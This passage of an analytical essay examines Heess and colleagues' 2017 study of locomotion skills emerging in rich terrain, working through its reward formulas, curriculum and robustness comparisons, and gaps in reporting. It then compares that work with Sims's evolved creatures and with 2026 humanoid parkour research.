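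In one of the paper's two controlled comparisons, a planar walker trained on courses that mixed low and high hurdles at random, and another trained on courses whose hurdles grew taller along the track. The second walker improved faster, both on a test course with low hurdles and on one with tall hurdles.

The graded course works because it matches the difficulty to the walker's skill. A walker reaches taller hurdles only after clearing the lower ones, so one that falls at the third hurdle has practiced only on the three lowest. On a random course, a beginner often faces a hurdle that it has almost no chance of clearing by luck, which is the bootstrap problem again. Wang's walkers avoided this problem in a similar way, by training on gradually steeper slopes.

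For the other comparison, Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers and four-legged creatures either on flat ground or on hurdles. They then changed the friction, added rubble, altered the strength of the motors and tilted the ground, without giving the policies any information about the changes. The policies trained on hurdles did notably better in some cases.

Both comparisons used what the paper calls "representative" policies, but it does not report how the researchers chose them or how much the results varied between runs. Runs of the same method can differ greatly, as Mania and colleagues later found with random search. The robustness test compared flat ground with a single type of obstacle, so it does not show that a mixture of obstacles is better than one kind.

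The humanoid was much less reliable than the other two bodies. Its results depended on the learning algorithm, the way it explored, the reward, the rule for ending a trial and the random starting weights. Runs with identical settings produced very different gaits, some slow to learn or odd-looking. Heess and colleagues obtained several good humanoids for each terrain, but did not report how many runs that took.

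### Testing the argument

The argument from environment to behavior has four steps:

1. The reward is simple and contains no term for jumping, crouching or turning.
2. Agents trained with this reward learned to jump, crouch and turn.
3. They learned these skills because of the terrain.
4. Rich surroundings will therefore produce rich behavior in other bodies and tasks too.

**Was the reward simple?** The planar walker's reward at each time step was

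r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10·[h below 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

Here *v* is the forward speed in metres per second, and *n* is 1 when the torso is upright, 0 when it is horizontal and −1 when it is upside down. The height of the torso above the feet is *h*, and the last term penalizes torque. The square bracket equals 1 when the torso is lower than 0.3 metres and 0 otherwise. For four invented walkers, leaving out the torque penalty, the reward works out as follows:

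| What the walker does | Speed | Torso height | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs upright | 2 m/s | 1.2 m | 20.5 |
| Runs in a crouch, torso upright | 2 m/s | 0.7 m | 20.0 |
| Drags itself along, lying flat | 2 m/s | 0.2 m | 9.0 |
| Stands still in front of a platform | 0 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.5 |

The walker loses half a point for crouching, the same as for slowing down by 0.05 metres per second. So the reward slightly discourages crouching, and the walker crouches because the platform would otherwise stop it. This supports the claim that the behavior comes from the surroundings. But the reward also penalizes crawling heavily, which rules out a family of movements.

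The humanoid's reward was

r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + s²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

where *s* is its sideways speed and *y* its distance from the center of the track. The bonus of 0.02 for not falling is worth about as much as moving forward at 2 centimetres per second, so standing still pays almost nothing, unlike in the Gym humanoid task. The rule for ending a trial was stricter than anything in the reward. In one version, the trial ended when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground, so a crawling humanoid could not collect any reward for long.

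These scores are tailored rather than aggregate in Nelson and colleagues' ranking. Gupta and colleagues describe the planar walker's reward as specific to its body, and a reward with a preferred torso height of 1.2 metres would not suit creatures of other sizes. But each body's reward stayed the same on every terrain, so it can't explain why the same body jumped on one course and crouched on another.

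The videos and time-lapse pictures show that the agents learned the skills. But the paper gives no success rates per obstacle, and the humanoid pictures are a selection from runs of uneven quality, much like Sims's pictures of his best creatures.

In one sense the terrain must have caused the skills, since no creature can learn to clear hurdles where there are none. A hurdle changes which movements earn reward, just as an extra term in the reward formula would. A designer who sets the height of a platform partly decides how low the walker will crouch, but not which joints it bends or when.

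Besides the terrain, the agents needed a view of the ground ahead, though the paper reports no comparison with policies that lacked it. They also needed suitable bodies. Hilly ground was surprisingly hard for the four-legged creature because its legs were short. In a more extreme case, Auerbach and Bongard found that a creature evolved on flat ground could not cross a field of icy blocks even after its rhythm had evolved again there.

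The stronger claim, that variety in the terrain is what matters, has less support. The paper does not show whether a walker trained on several kinds of obstacle jumped better than one trained only on gaps. The comparison with graded hurdles shows that the order of difficulty matters, at least for one walker.

Heess and colleagues did not claim that varied surroundings would be sufficient for other bodies and tasks, and the evolutionary experiments justify that caution. Icy ground that was too difficult led to simpler bodies. In Gupta's experiments, creatures on hilly ground crawled like snakes until the researchers began ending trials when a creature fell.

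### Comparison with Sims

The 2017 agents and Sims's land creatures both got their gaits from a score for moving forward, but most of the other choices differed.

| | Sims, 1994 | Heess and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Ground speed over the test, after a settling period | Forward speed at each time step, with penalties for effort and, depending on the body, for posture or leaving the center |
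| Body | Evolved together with the controller | Three bodies designed by people |
| Senses | Joint angles, contacts and, for some creatures, the direction of a light | Joint angles and speeds, usually contacts and balance, and the height of the ground ahead |
| Surroundings | The same flat floor or still water in every test | A new random course in every trial |
| Search | Genetic algorithm with 300 creatures | Reinforcement learning on one network at a time |
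| Generality | Usually one gait per creature, though some could steer toward a light | One controller that changes its movement to suit the obstacle |

Sims had already shown that simply scoring creatures on speed can produce gaits that nobody designed, and that the surroundings shape those gaits, as when his watersnake's descendants evolved to crawl. He also mentioned that objects could be placed on the floor to make the world more complex, but he reported no results from doing so. Other parts of the 2017 method also had precedents. Jakobi had used random variation between trials to make gaits robust, and researchers using incremental evolution had introduced difficulties gradually. Evolutionary researchers also knew that creatures exploit whatever the score doesn't constrain, and the humanoid's odd gaits were another example.

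The main advance was a single controller that senses the terrain ahead and adapts its movement to it. The 2017 planar walker could see a hurdle 8 metres away and adjust its steps before jumping, whereas a Sims walker could at most react after touching it. The 2017 controllers changed their behavior within a few seconds on the same course, while sensorless creatures adapt to different terrain by evolving over generations.

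In animation, Xue Bin Peng, Glen Berseth and Michiel van de Panne had already used deep reinforcement learning for terrain-adaptive locomotion in 2016. According to Heess and colleagues, that work imposed considerable structure on the solution, much more than their own did.

The 2017 paper cites the animation tradition at length, including four works that van de Panne co-wrote. None of its 31 references is to Sims or to work in evolutionary robotics. The researchers may have known of that work, but a reader of the paper would not learn that others had been getting locomotion from simple scores since the early 1990s. Sims had cited van de Panne's 1993 work on random controllers, so both lines of research draw on van de Panne. Gupta and colleagues cite both Sims and the 2017 paper.

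### How robots learn parkour in 2026

Physical humanoid robots now cross obstacle courses using their own cameras. *Echo in the Steps* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steps accurately on footholds only 20 centimetres wide, using a policy that retains information from earlier depth-camera frames. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a person steers the robot with speed commands, and the policy converts these and a 32-by-18-pixel depth image into joint targets. Such a robot must match the commanded speed, whereas the 2017 agents received more reward for going faster.

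*Deep Whole-body Parkour* (Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines two current approaches to produce vaults and dive-rolls on uneven ground. According to the paper, controllers that sense the terrain handle it well but move only on their feet, while controllers trained to track given movements can reproduce complex skills but don't respond to the surroundings.

*Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026), by a team that includes Karen Liu, describes a similar combination. A program first joins pieces of human movement into long sequences. Reinforcement learning then trains expert policies to follow those sequences, and a single policy that uses a depth camera learns from all the experts. The robot climbed obstacles up to 1.25 metres high, 96 percent of its own height, and chose for itself whether to step over, climb or vault.

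Nelson and colleagues rank fitness functions by how much prior knowledge they contain, and a reward for following human movement falls in the class with the most. The human movements largely determine what a vault looks like, and the obstacle determines when the robot vaults and how it adjusts its approach.
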